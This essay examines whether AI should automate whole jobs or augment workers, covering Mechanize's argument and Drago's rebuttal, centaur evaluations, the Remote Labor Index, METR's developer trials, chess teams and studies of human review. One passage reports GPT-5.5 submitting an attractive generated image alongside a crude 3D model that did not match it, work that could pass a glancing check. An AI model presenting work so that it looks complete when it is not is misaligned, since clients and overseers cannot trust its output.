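The founders of Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up, think nobody can stop autonomous systems for long. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI in 2022, announced in April 2025 that Mechanize, his new company, aimed for the "full automation of all work". *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that many people on social media attacked him for it. The company has said it will have succeeded once AI can do nearly everything a person does at a computer. Its backers include Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, and Jeff Dean of Google, according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud*.

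In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call the choice between tools that assist workers and agents that replace them a "false choice". They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, and argue that barriers can delay the water but can't change where it ends up.

The three founders first point out that inventors repeatedly make the same discovery at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that industry still uses to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Isolated societies have also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a standing army, although the Aztecs' civilisation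 had developed separately from Spain's for more than 10,000 years. The founders conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies find it once they have the necessary earlier inventions.

The founders then consider technologies that people have held back. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and dams did much the same job for nearly the same price, but have not given up nuclear weapons because those have no substitute. Human cloning seems to be an exception, but it would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little. The founders expect AI to resemble nuclear weapons, because a country that rejected it would quickly become much poorer than the rest.

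Barnett and colleagues argue that AI will replace workers as well as help them, and they illustrate this with two ways to clean rooms. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a factory can make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms at once with no person present. They accept that AI will augment workers for a while, but only because it can't yet do the whole job.

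Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, answers the founders point by point. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building AI models that each serve one person, so he has a commercial interest in the opposite forecast. He notes that the founders list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations all made. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used carts or wheelbarrows on their wide paved roads, so they evidently had another way of moving goods. He also argues that the founders' theory cannot be disproved, because if a society fails to develop something, they can say that it gave no decisive advantage or that not enough time has passed.

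Drago's main counterexample is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for solar panels before the panels could compete with coal, and as production grew, the price fell until they could. People changed which technology won by deciding which one to develop first. He hopes people will do the same with AI that assists them, and he expects workers to pay well for anything that keeps them employable. But he thinks there may be a deadline, because once enough people have lost their incomes, they can no longer pay for it.

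This is good evidence against the claim that people can't affect the order of inventions. It is weaker evidence about AI, because solar panels and coal plants both produce electricity, and a buyer can't tell which one it came from. Augmentation would have to match automation on both cost and quality, and a cleaner with a better vacuum probably won't match the robots. Drago also relied on the agents of 2025 being clumsy, and agents have since become less so. His alternative, which he admits is speculative, is most plausible for work where the person's own judgment is part of what the customer wants, and least plausible for cleaning rooms.

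Drago also objects that people who truly believed full automation was inevitable would not need to work for it, yet the Mechanize post ends with a recruitment notice. The joke is fair, but this isn't quite a contradiction, because the founders say people can still choose whether to hasten the change. But if the only choice is about timing, inevitability can't justify the company. By bringing full automation forward a year, Mechanize would give people its benefits a year earlier and a year less to decide how everyone will live without wages. Whether that is a good exchange depends entirely on the founders' other claim, that full automation is desirable.

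They expect great material abundance, cures that would extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. Barnett told an interviewer that if society becomes much wealthier, "that just outweighs the downsides of people losing their jobs". These benefits would be enormous, and a person dying of a disease that faster economic growth could cure has good reason to want them soon.

But earlier in 2025 Barnett had written, in an article that Drago quotes, that wages had roughly a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He reasoned that land, energy and other resources limit what an extra worker can produce, and that a machine able to do the same work may cost less to run than a person costs to feed. People would then have to live on investments, welfare or charity. The company answers that rich countries already redistribute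 a lot, even though the wealthy would prefer to keep the money, and that Qatar shows a state can share wealth its citizens did not earn by working.

Drago replies that many other oil states have treated their people badly, because a government funded by oil has little reason to invest in them. He thinks the states that do share the money usually do so because citizens can threaten the government's power, and he expects automated repression to remove that threat. Brynjolfsson similarly fears that people who live on payments from others would have nothing to withhold. Barnett himself had written that people might eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and that in that case AGI "may well be negative for human welfare".

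## Which comparison shows that a system works

The founders of Mechanize want machines that can do whole jobs. To test whether a machine can, an experimenter gives it a job, leaves it alone, and compares the result with a person's work. To test for Engelbart's aim, the experimenter would instead give the machine to some people and not others, then compare the two groups. A system can do well on one test and badly on the other, so people who disagree about whether AI "works" are often citing different tests.

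Most AI researchers test the machine alone. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) point out that the field usually calls a problem solved when the best system, without human help, beats a human baseline. They think this convention pushes developers towards replacing people, because developers improve whatever the benchmarks (standard tests) measure.

Whether a machine outperforms a person also depends on the test conditions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32 hours. It also describes a diagnostic system that got at least 80% of 304 difficult published cases right, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the experimenters had barred the physicians from using search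 engines or asking colleagues. Doctors without a search engine are easier to outperform, so they would also be a misleading control group in a test of augmentation.

### Human augmentation and synergy

Human augmentation is the gain of a person working with AI over the same kind of person working alone. Synergy means that a person and an AI together do better than whichever of the two does better alone. Suppose a hospital tries out software that reads scans, with these invented results:

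| Who reads the scans | Correct readings out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 800 |
| Software alone | 920 |
| Doctor using the software | 880 |

human augmentation = 880 − 800 = +80

synergy = 880 − 920 = −40

The doctor corrected 30 of the software's 80 mistakes but overruled it on 70 scans that it had read correctly. She read scans more accurately with the software than without it, but the software alone would have made 40 fewer mistakes. Margondai and colleagues report that simply combining a person with an AI often gives worse results than the better of the two would achieve alone.

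A company selling assistants for doctors could advertise the gain of 80, and a company selling autonomous readers could advertise the loss of 40, both from the same trial. Which comparison matters to the hospital depends on what it is allowed to do. If the law requires a doctor to decide every case, the hospital can't get the 920, and the gain of 80 is a good reason to buy the software. If the software may work alone, the hospital needs some other reason to keep the doctor on this task.

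In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) treat synergy, which they call complementarity, as a yes-or-no property that a team has if its total error is smaller than the person's and smaller than the machine's. They don't think synergy is enough to recommend a team. A very unskilled person and a very inaccurate program can have it if their combined error is slightly smaller than either's alone. The gain may be tiny or take the doctor an extra hour a day, and an average gain can hide losses for one group of patients. The hospital can also check for synergy only after it knows the correct readings, so the doctor can't use the result to decide whether to trust the software on the scan in front of her. Ferrario and colleagues would use past synergy as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable, alongside others such as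 whether the result holds after a software update.

Getting all three numbers can be difficult where nobody will let a machine act alone. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem for decisions about cash bail. They randomly chose which cases came with a computer-generated risk score, left every decision to a judge, and estimated statistically how accurate an algorithm would have been without the judge. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, so the system fails the test for augmentation. It also fails the test for autonomy, because replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions less accurate.

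### Friedman's "fundamental theorem"

Medicine had an explicit yardstick for augmentation well before chatbots. In 2009 Charles Friedman, a specialist in biomedical informatics (the study of how people use information in medicine and biology), proposed a "fundamental theorem" for his field. It holds that a person working in partnership with an information resource is better than the same person without it:

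(person + resource) > person

Friedman proposed that a person working with an information resource does better than the same person without it. This is a goal more than a theorem, since nobody can prove it in general and plenty of bad software has made its users perform worse. He added that he was not claiming the resource is better than the person. He also concluded that the resource has to offer something the person doesn't already know, and that whether the two do better together depends on how they interact, which nobody can predict by studying the resource alone.

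Friedman's theorem is a stricter test than it looks. A hospital can't show that the theorem holds by measuring its software's accuracy, because doctors may ignore the software or misread it. The hospital also can't compare an expert who has the software with a novice who doesn't, because the theorem compares the same person with and without the software.

But the theorem has no term for the machine working alone. This mattered little in 2009, when few hospitals could have replaced a doctor with a program. In the scan example, the theorem holds because 880 is more than 800, but it doesn't show that the doctor is lowering the result. The theorem also leaves "better" undefined. A doctor who reads scans faster but slightly less accurately might seem better to a manager and worse to a patient. Finally, the theorem compares the person with and without the resource on the job at hand, so the comparison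 would not show that a doctor was gradually forgetting how to read scans unaided.

### Centaur evaluations

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, want machine-learning researchers to put people into the benchmarks themselves. Brynjolfsson had blamed the Turing test for giving researchers the wrong target, and this is his proposal for a better one. In a "centaur evaluation", people and AI solve tasks jointly and receive a joint score. (Chess players call a team of human and computer a centaur, after the creature that is half human and half horse.)

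Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a web page about the project, explains how such a test works. The designer must specify who takes part and with what training, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the outcome. The score is then a function of two inputs:

Y = f(K, L)

Here K is the computing budget, L is the minutes of human time, and Y is the performance of the team. Setting K to zero gives the person alone, and setting L to zero gives the machine alone. A full centaur evaluation therefore measures both human augmentation and synergy, and shows how much each extra minute of human time improves performance. In an invented example, a model drafting contracts scores 70 alone, 85 with ten minutes of a lawyer's attention, and 88 with an hour. The first ten minutes add an average of 1.5 points each, and the remaining fifty add an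 average of 0.06. A law firm could use those numbers to decide how much review to pay for, which it could not do with a single score for the model.

One reason for such tests is that models soon get nearly full marks on exam-style benchmarks, which then stop distinguishing between them. Another is that researchers can't tell whether an explanation helps people without showing it to them. Kulveit and colleagues add that the most accurate program is not always the best teammate, because people may struggle to predict where a complicated one will go wrong. Suppose a tenth of scans are blurry, and a program misreads all of those but gets the rest right, making it 90% accurate. If a doctor reads the blurry scans herself and gets 80% of them right, the combined accuracy is 98%. A program that is 92% accurate but makes unpredictable mistakes would score higher when tested alone, but the doctor would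 not know which scans to check.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson also expect centaur evaluations to steer developers towards augmentation, but this is less certain. Companies build agents largely because customers will pay for them, and a new leaderboard won't change that. The tests could even speed up automation. Kulveit and colleagues ask researchers to publish logs of people working with AI, including the failures. A log of a lawyer correcting a model's contracts is also useful for training a model to do the work without the lawyer. Symrise's perfumers taught their software in much the same way.

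The practical objections to testing with people are cost, variation between people, and the choice of participants. A developer can run a model on thousands of problems overnight. An experiment with people needs ethical approval, recruitment, wages, and many participants, because people vary so much. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 60% to 65% in the share of tasks solved, an experimenter needs about 1,500 attempts with the tool and 1,500 without. If each attempt takes an hour and costs $50, one comparison costs $150,000. The experimenter would need fewer attempts if the same people worked both with and without the tool, because each person would serve as their own control.

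Kulveit and colleagues accept that not every version of a model can have such a trial. They would use cheap tests of the model alone for routine checks, language models trained to behave like users during product development, and real participants shortly before release. The simulated users probably show less bias, fatigue, emotion and variety than real people, and these traits are part of what makes people hard to help.

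Money is less help in choosing participants. If each company brings its own users, the leaderboard will partly reflect how good those users are at working with AI. If the organisers hire a random crowd, a tool built for surgeons or tax lawyers will look worse than it is. Kulveit and colleagues suggest first developing a good measure of people's skill with AI, because they think team scores won't mean much without one.

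*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind for programmers. Models alone solved 0.67% of the problems, while 45 people experienced in coding with and without AI solved 18.89% unaided and 31.11% with AI. The models' near-zero score is weaker evidence of synergy than it looks, because the researchers kept a problem only if a standard model solved it in at most 5% of attempts and no leading model did so in more than 10%. The rise of 12 percentage points in what people could solve is more informative, though the design favoured the tool here too, since the problems included tedious parts and the scoring penalised slow work. A benchmark like this also stops requiring a person once a new model can solve its problems alone.

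Kulveit and colleagues propose a trial that avoids the selection problem by using real issues from open-source software projects. Some issues would go to a developer alone, some to an AI alone, some to a developer and an AI working together in real time, and some to a pair taking turns. The experimenters would count the issues resolved, measure the time taken, and check whether developers accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones. They would also test the developers without AI before and after the trial to see whether working with AI had taught them anything.

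### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests autonomy on 240 real freelance projects, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The researchers collected most of them by paying freelancers for work they had already done. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and accompanying files and has to produce the finished work.

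Human evaluators then judge whether the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, with no partial credit for work that nearly does.

People appear in this test only as judges, so L is zero in Haupt and Brynjolfsson's formula. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that required interaction with other people, so that every brief would contain all the information an agent needed. This was sensible for a benchmark, but it leaves out working out what the problem is, a part of the job that Licklider thought especially important.

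In October 2025 the best agent completed six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Part of the improvement may have come from a more generous set-up, which allowed up to 24 hours and $150 per project and had a second agent criticise the work. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 of the 240 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

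A sixteenfold increase in thirteen months is strong evidence for the view that machines will do whole jobs. But a client still couldn't hand over 41.3% of projects without checking the results, because the client doesn't know beforehand which ones will succeed. The length of a job doesn't help predict this, since the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as human working time rose. Agents took minutes to finish some art and coding jobs that would have taken a person hours, but failed at some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music.

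Somebody has to inspect the work, and this can take skill. In one project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to design and render a bathroom. It supplied an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that looked nothing like the picture. A client who only glanced at the picture would have been pleased. The Center for AI Safety tried to automate the judging with an AI judge adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier AI models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%.

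The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, though other employers may set a different standard.

An automation rate of 2.5% also can't show how much the agents could help freelancers, which might be a lot or not at all. If an agent does nine-tenths of an animation but spoils the ending, the index counts the attempt as a failure, but an animator who fixes the ending might save two days. Another failed attempt might be so muddled that starting again is quicker.

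### METR's developers

The best-known test of whether AI helps skilled people is a randomised trial by the evaluation group METR (2026), which has since published results from a second one. The first trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly chose whether to allow AI tools for each one. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

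By late 2026 that slowdown was out of date. It applied to developers using the tools of early 2025 on large projects they knew very well. METR started its second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many developers were using agents that could carry out a whole coding task.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
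|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the originals, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't establish that AI saved any time. METR still thinks it likely that developers were gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, partly because of problems with the experiment. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

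A trial could understate how much time AI saves if developers keep out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. If she used it for everything, she would finish in 13.8 hours instead of 20, a saving of 31%. If she keeps the three tasks with the largest savings out of the trial, the experimenters will measure a saving of 10%.

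The data contain a hint of this pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The reanalysis could cover only the tasks developers submitted, so it can't show how much time AI saved on the ones they kept back.

### Why uplift results date quickly

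Both of METR's trials are uplift studies, experiments that compare people who have an AI tool with people who don't. Such studies go out of date quickly, partly because companies release new models faster than researchers can recruit people, run a trial and publish the results. The Remote Labor Index has less of this problem because its organisers can give each new model the same 240 projects and need people only to judge the work.

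Participants also get better at using the tools, and some then refuse to work without them, so the experimenters lose their control group. Some of METR's developers said that they now attempted different kinds of tasks. Some also did unrelated work while an agent was running, which makes hours per task a poor measure of their productivity.

As a result, evidence about machines working alone tends to be more recent than evidence about people working with them. The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, while the 41.3% automation rate was measured with a model from November 2026. In the summer of 2025, the slowdown was a fair reason to doubt that AI was speeding up expert programmers, but it no longer is.

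Arguments for keeping a person involved can become outdated in the same way. Suppose an earlier version of the hospital's software had read 820 scans correctly alone and 860 with the doctor's help. The hospital would have had good evidence of synergy and might have made a rule that a doctor must review every scan. With the new version, which reads 920 correctly alone and 880 with the doctor, the rule results in 40 fewer correct readings. Safety tests can become outdated too. Kulveit and colleagues point out that tests of whether a model could help somebody design a biological weapon are tests of a person and an AI together. If one model gave little help, that is only weak evidence that its successor will also give little help.

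Findings about people may stay true longer than findings about tools. The developers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI had sped them up, even after finishing the work, and METR is still cautious about developers' own reports of very large gains. The trial had only sixteen developers, but their mistake is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people whether AI helps them, such as the American Medical Association's.

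METR is considering several new designs, each with a drawback. Shorter and better-paid trials might persuade more developers to give up AI for a while, but they would cost more per hour. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding back the ones where AI helps most, but they would no longer be doing their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also stop them from holding back tasks, but recruitment would be even harder because some would have to give up AI altogether.

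## Whether a person improves on a machine that is already better

The doctor in the scan example made fewer mistakes with the software than without it, but the software alone would have made fewer still. The figures in that example were invented, so they can't show how often this happens. If people can nearly always add something to a machine's work, keeping them involved will improve results however good machines become. But if they usually make a strong machine's results worse, there has to be a reason other than accuracy to keep them involved.

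Fred Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, took the optimistic view in a 1994 lecture, published as *The Computer Scientist as Toolsmith II* (Brooks, 1996). He claimed that "at any given level of available systems technology" a mind and a machine together can beat a machine that imitates a mind and works alone. He summarized this as IA > AI, where IA stands for systems that amplify intelligence. His evidence was AI's record so far. Expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists, had become extremely hard to maintain at about 2,500 or 3,000 rules. AI researchers who had promised giant brains were now offering a "pilot's assistant" or a "drilling advisor". This record showed that the machines of 1994 needed people, but Brooks's claim covered every later level of technology too.

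The best possible team of a person and a machine must do at least as well as the machine alone, because the person can always accept the machine's answer. This seems to support him, but like Gwern's proof about agents and tools, it compares only the best possible systems. A real team may do worse than the machine because the person doesn't know which answers to accept.

### Brooks's bet

As a test, Brooks proposed that if a computer ever beat the world chess champion, the champion should play it again with the help of a good chess program, and he said he would bet on the pair. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The closest thing to Brooks's rematch was "freestyle" chess, in which players could use any computer help they liked during the game.

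In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers defeated teams of strong grandmasters in the first of eight large freestyle tournaments (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). The amateurs were rated 1685 and 1398, which is ordinary club level. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov described his interest in having people and machines play as partners. In a passage quoted by the blog Teeming Multitudes (2010), he wrote that the chess supercomputer Hydra had been no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. He thought the amateurs won because they were good at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into the right positions. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

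So the amateurs improved on programs that would have easily beaten either of them. They contributed a sense of which positions the programs should analyze more deeply, which is a different skill from playing chess well.

Freestyle teams probably did have an advantage over programs playing alone, though a smaller one than Kasparov's story suggests. Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, used a stronger program from 2013 to grade 850 performances by teams and 849 by programs alone between 2005 and 2008. In Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), the teams took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked performances by how often the moves matched the stronger program's choice, but slightly less than half of the top places when he ranked them by the average size of the errors. Many of the best computer-only games had longer time limits, which helped the programs.

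The economist Tyler Cowen had argued in his book *Average is Over* that a person with a computer was stronger than a computer alone, provided the person knew what they were doing. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (November 2013), he asked whether that was about to change. In the part of his post quoted in Capitalist Imperialist Pig's *Rise of the Machines....Again* (2013), how much a person adds depends on the length of the chess game. People had added nothing for years in games of 30 or 60 seconds. In 90-minute games, the best human-computer teams had beaten programs in about 2008, but Cowen was no longer sure that they still did. Some commentators thought people helped only when they had about a day for each move.

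Correspondence chess games last for months or years, and the rules let players use any program. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, explains in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how he used to beat opponents who also had computers. In one game, a respected opening book recommended castling on move 21, and the programs of the time also favored it because it left White a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that Black could then set up a blockade and draw, so he moved a rook instead and won.

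New programs based on neural networks nearly ended such wins. In the championship final, Edwards found a long plan to force an opponent's pawn up the board. The first part took 37 moves. The next would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let his opponent claim a draw, so he had to try something else and the game was drawn. He won two of his 16 games in that final. The Spectator attributes one win to an opponent's clerical error, and the other came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The other 120 games in the final produced one ordinary win. The 34th final began in December 2024. Tani (2026) told the sport's governing body in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished by August 2026, "unfortunately all in draws!"

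These draws don't prove that the players contribute nothing. Both sides have strong programs, and if good play by both sides leads to a draw, neither player can win, whatever they add. A cleaner test would match a player with a program against the same program alone, though a program that almost never makes a losing mistake leaves a partner very little to improve. In 2005 the player with a program would probably have won that match, as Brooks bet, but today it would probably be a draw.

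It is also unusually hard for a person to help in chess, because the program has complete information about the position. A doctor, by contrast, may have noticed something about the patient that nobody entered into the computer.

### When overruling the machine pays

Suppose a machine gives the right answer with probability *a*, and a person reviews every answer. The person turns a share *c* of the wrong answers into right ones, and spoils a share *s* of the right ones by overruling them. Then:

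team's accuracy = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

The team beats the machine alone when the errors the person corrects outnumber the right answers the person spoils:

(1 − a) × c > a × s

Rearranging this gives the largest share of right answers that the person can afford to spoil:

s < c × (1 − a) ÷ a

The table shows what this means for a reviewer who corrects 30% of the machine's errors.

| Machine's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 answers | Errors corrected | Right answers | Share of right answers the reviewer can overturn and break even |
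|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 90 | 700 | 12.9% |
| 90% | 100 | 30 | 900 | 3.3% |
| 99% | 10 | 3 | 990 | 0.3% |

The reviewer is equally good at finding errors in all three rows. With the most accurate machine, she can wrongly change only three of the 990 correct answers before she adds more errors than she removes. The doctor in the scan example corrected 30 of the software's 80 errors, a better rate than this reviewer's. The doctor could have overruled the software on 30 of the 920 scans it had read correctly without increasing the total number of errors, but she overruled it on 70.

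To improve on a machine with accuracy a, a person must be more than a ÷ (1 − a) times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. That factor is about 2.3 for a machine that is 70% accurate, 9 at 90%, and 99 at 99%. Few people can tell right answers from wrong ones that reliably in work where they would often be wrong themselves.

The rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. If missing a tumour does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, a doctor who finds three tumours the machine missed and raises 20 false alarms lowers the accuracy but still helps the patients overall. The rule also counts an error as corrected only if the person supplies the right answer. In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting the wrong answer is enough, but a lawyer who spots a bad clause in a contract may replace it with another bad clause.

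*c* may also change as machines improve. The obvious errors may disappear first, leaving the reviewer with errors that are rarer and harder to see.

### Broken legs

The American psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with simple statistical formulas in the 1950s, described the kind of case in which a person should overrule a formula. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he nearly always does. Somebody who knows the man has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction, because the formula, though it may be excellent, has no information about the leg.

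Such cases show that a person who is less accurate overall can still improve on a machine. But people also override the machine because of exceptions that are too minor to justify it. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, define a formal condition called Human Correction, which holds if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases where the final decision follows the person against the machine. Their other condition, Algorithmic Correction, holds if the person is wrong in more than half of the cases where the decision follows the machine against the person.

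They prove that if a team always keeps an answer that the person and the machine agree on, it achieves synergy exactly when both conditions hold. If the machine is more accurate than the person, Human Correction alone is enough. For yes-or-no decisions by such a team, this is equivalent to the break-even rule. A hospital could check it by reviewing every case where a doctor overruled the software and counting how often the doctor was right.

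Campagner and colleagues then examined seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the machine's, and made a final decision. The last two columns come from adding up the counts they published.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Machine alone | Together | Machine's errors corrected | Machine's right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
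| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

In the first four studies the machine was better than the clinicians, and their involvement made the results worse. In the last three the clinicians were at least slightly better than the machine, and the team beat both. The bleeding study shows how demanding the rule is. The clinicians corrected 49% of the machine's errors but spoiled 16% of its right answers, when the most they could have spoiled without doing worse than the machine alone was just under 10%.

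Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the first four studies a "dominance trap". They suggest that people can come to rely too much on a much stronger machine, which discourages them from correcting it. By their own counts, though, the clinicians in those studies lost accuracy mainly by refusing good advice. They kept 85% to 91% of their right answers when the machine was wrong, but accepted only 16% to 41% of the machine's good corrections when they were wrong themselves. In the colorectal study, clinicians accepted 77% of the machine's good corrections and kept 64% of their own right answers when it was wrong, and clinician and machine together did better than either alone.

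The "trap" may therefore be mostly arithmetic. The better the machine is, the more often it is right when the two disagree, so a clinician who overrides it just as readily as before will reduce accuracy more. The seven studies differ too much to settle this. Five used simulated advice, and the two that used real software, on X-rays and colorectal lesions, both found synergy.

### Two surveys of the evidence

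*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. It put results from different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by how much the scores typically vary. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64. But they did worse, by 0.23, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone called this the team's most surprising finding.

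The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment over the machine's. That would also explain the seven medical studies. The freestyle amateurs are an exception, since they were poor at chess but good at managing chess programs.

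In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update covering only generative AI, which produces text, images and other content (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents did most of the review, searching 15,495 records and extracting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

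This is strong evidence that AI helps people, because the gain is of similar size even though the experiments are almost entirely different and use a different kind of AI. There is much less evidence about synergy, since only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and those experiments may not be typical. The estimated loss is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so these figures don't show that teams are getting worse. The comparison is also slightly biased against teams. It measures them against whichever of the person and the AI scored higher, and when the two are about equally good, that tends to be the one that got lucky.

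In the update, teams did better on both measures when the person and the AI divided the work, for instance by taking different parts of a task. The break-even rule suggests this is because a person who handles only the parts she does better cannot spoil the machine's right answers elsewhere. In the 2024 survey, however, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input in more than 95% of the systems, and only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

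The finding about divided work still needs a direct test. It comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory. The finding is also only that teams with divided work did better than other teams, not that they beat the better partner alone. Relying on such comparisons is risky because their results can change. In the 2024 analysis, it made no clear difference whether the AI explained its answers, but in the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone.

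The average also covers results ranging from large gains to large losses, so an employer can't use it to predict what will happen in one office. Because the survey includes only peer-reviewed experiments, many of them tested models that companies have since replaced.

### Errors that people could have fixed

Two experiments on overseeing AI in 2026 measured how much people could have improved on recent language models and how much of that improvement they achieved. The tasks included checking facts and detecting deception.

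*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with more than 420 members of the public. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have added 8.9 points to the model's score. The best practical method, which chose according to how confident each side was, added 0.4 points. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

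The referee failed mainly because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception tasks, its confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance. The insurer's policy of reviewing only the riskiest claims would not work with such a model.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used 3,957 questions on which models did fairly badly, which left more room for people to improve on the model's answers. They had 416 paid raters, three of whom voted on each question. The raters got 62.5% right and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions the raters were right and the model was wrong, so choosing the correct answer whenever either the raters or the model had it would have scored 78%.

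People were also a better second opinion than another model. Sonnet and Google's Gemini tended to get the same questions wrong, while people's errors overlapped less with the models' errors. On questions set aside for testing, a perfect referee choosing between a person's answer and a model's would have scored 78% or 79%, compared with 75% for one choosing between the two models. This is the study's most encouraging result for keeping people in oversight, because it shows that people who are no more accurate than a model can still correctly answer some questions it gets wrong.

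Shi and colleagues then tested raters who had help. In one version, the raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, with a short reason for each.

| | Raters alone | Raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
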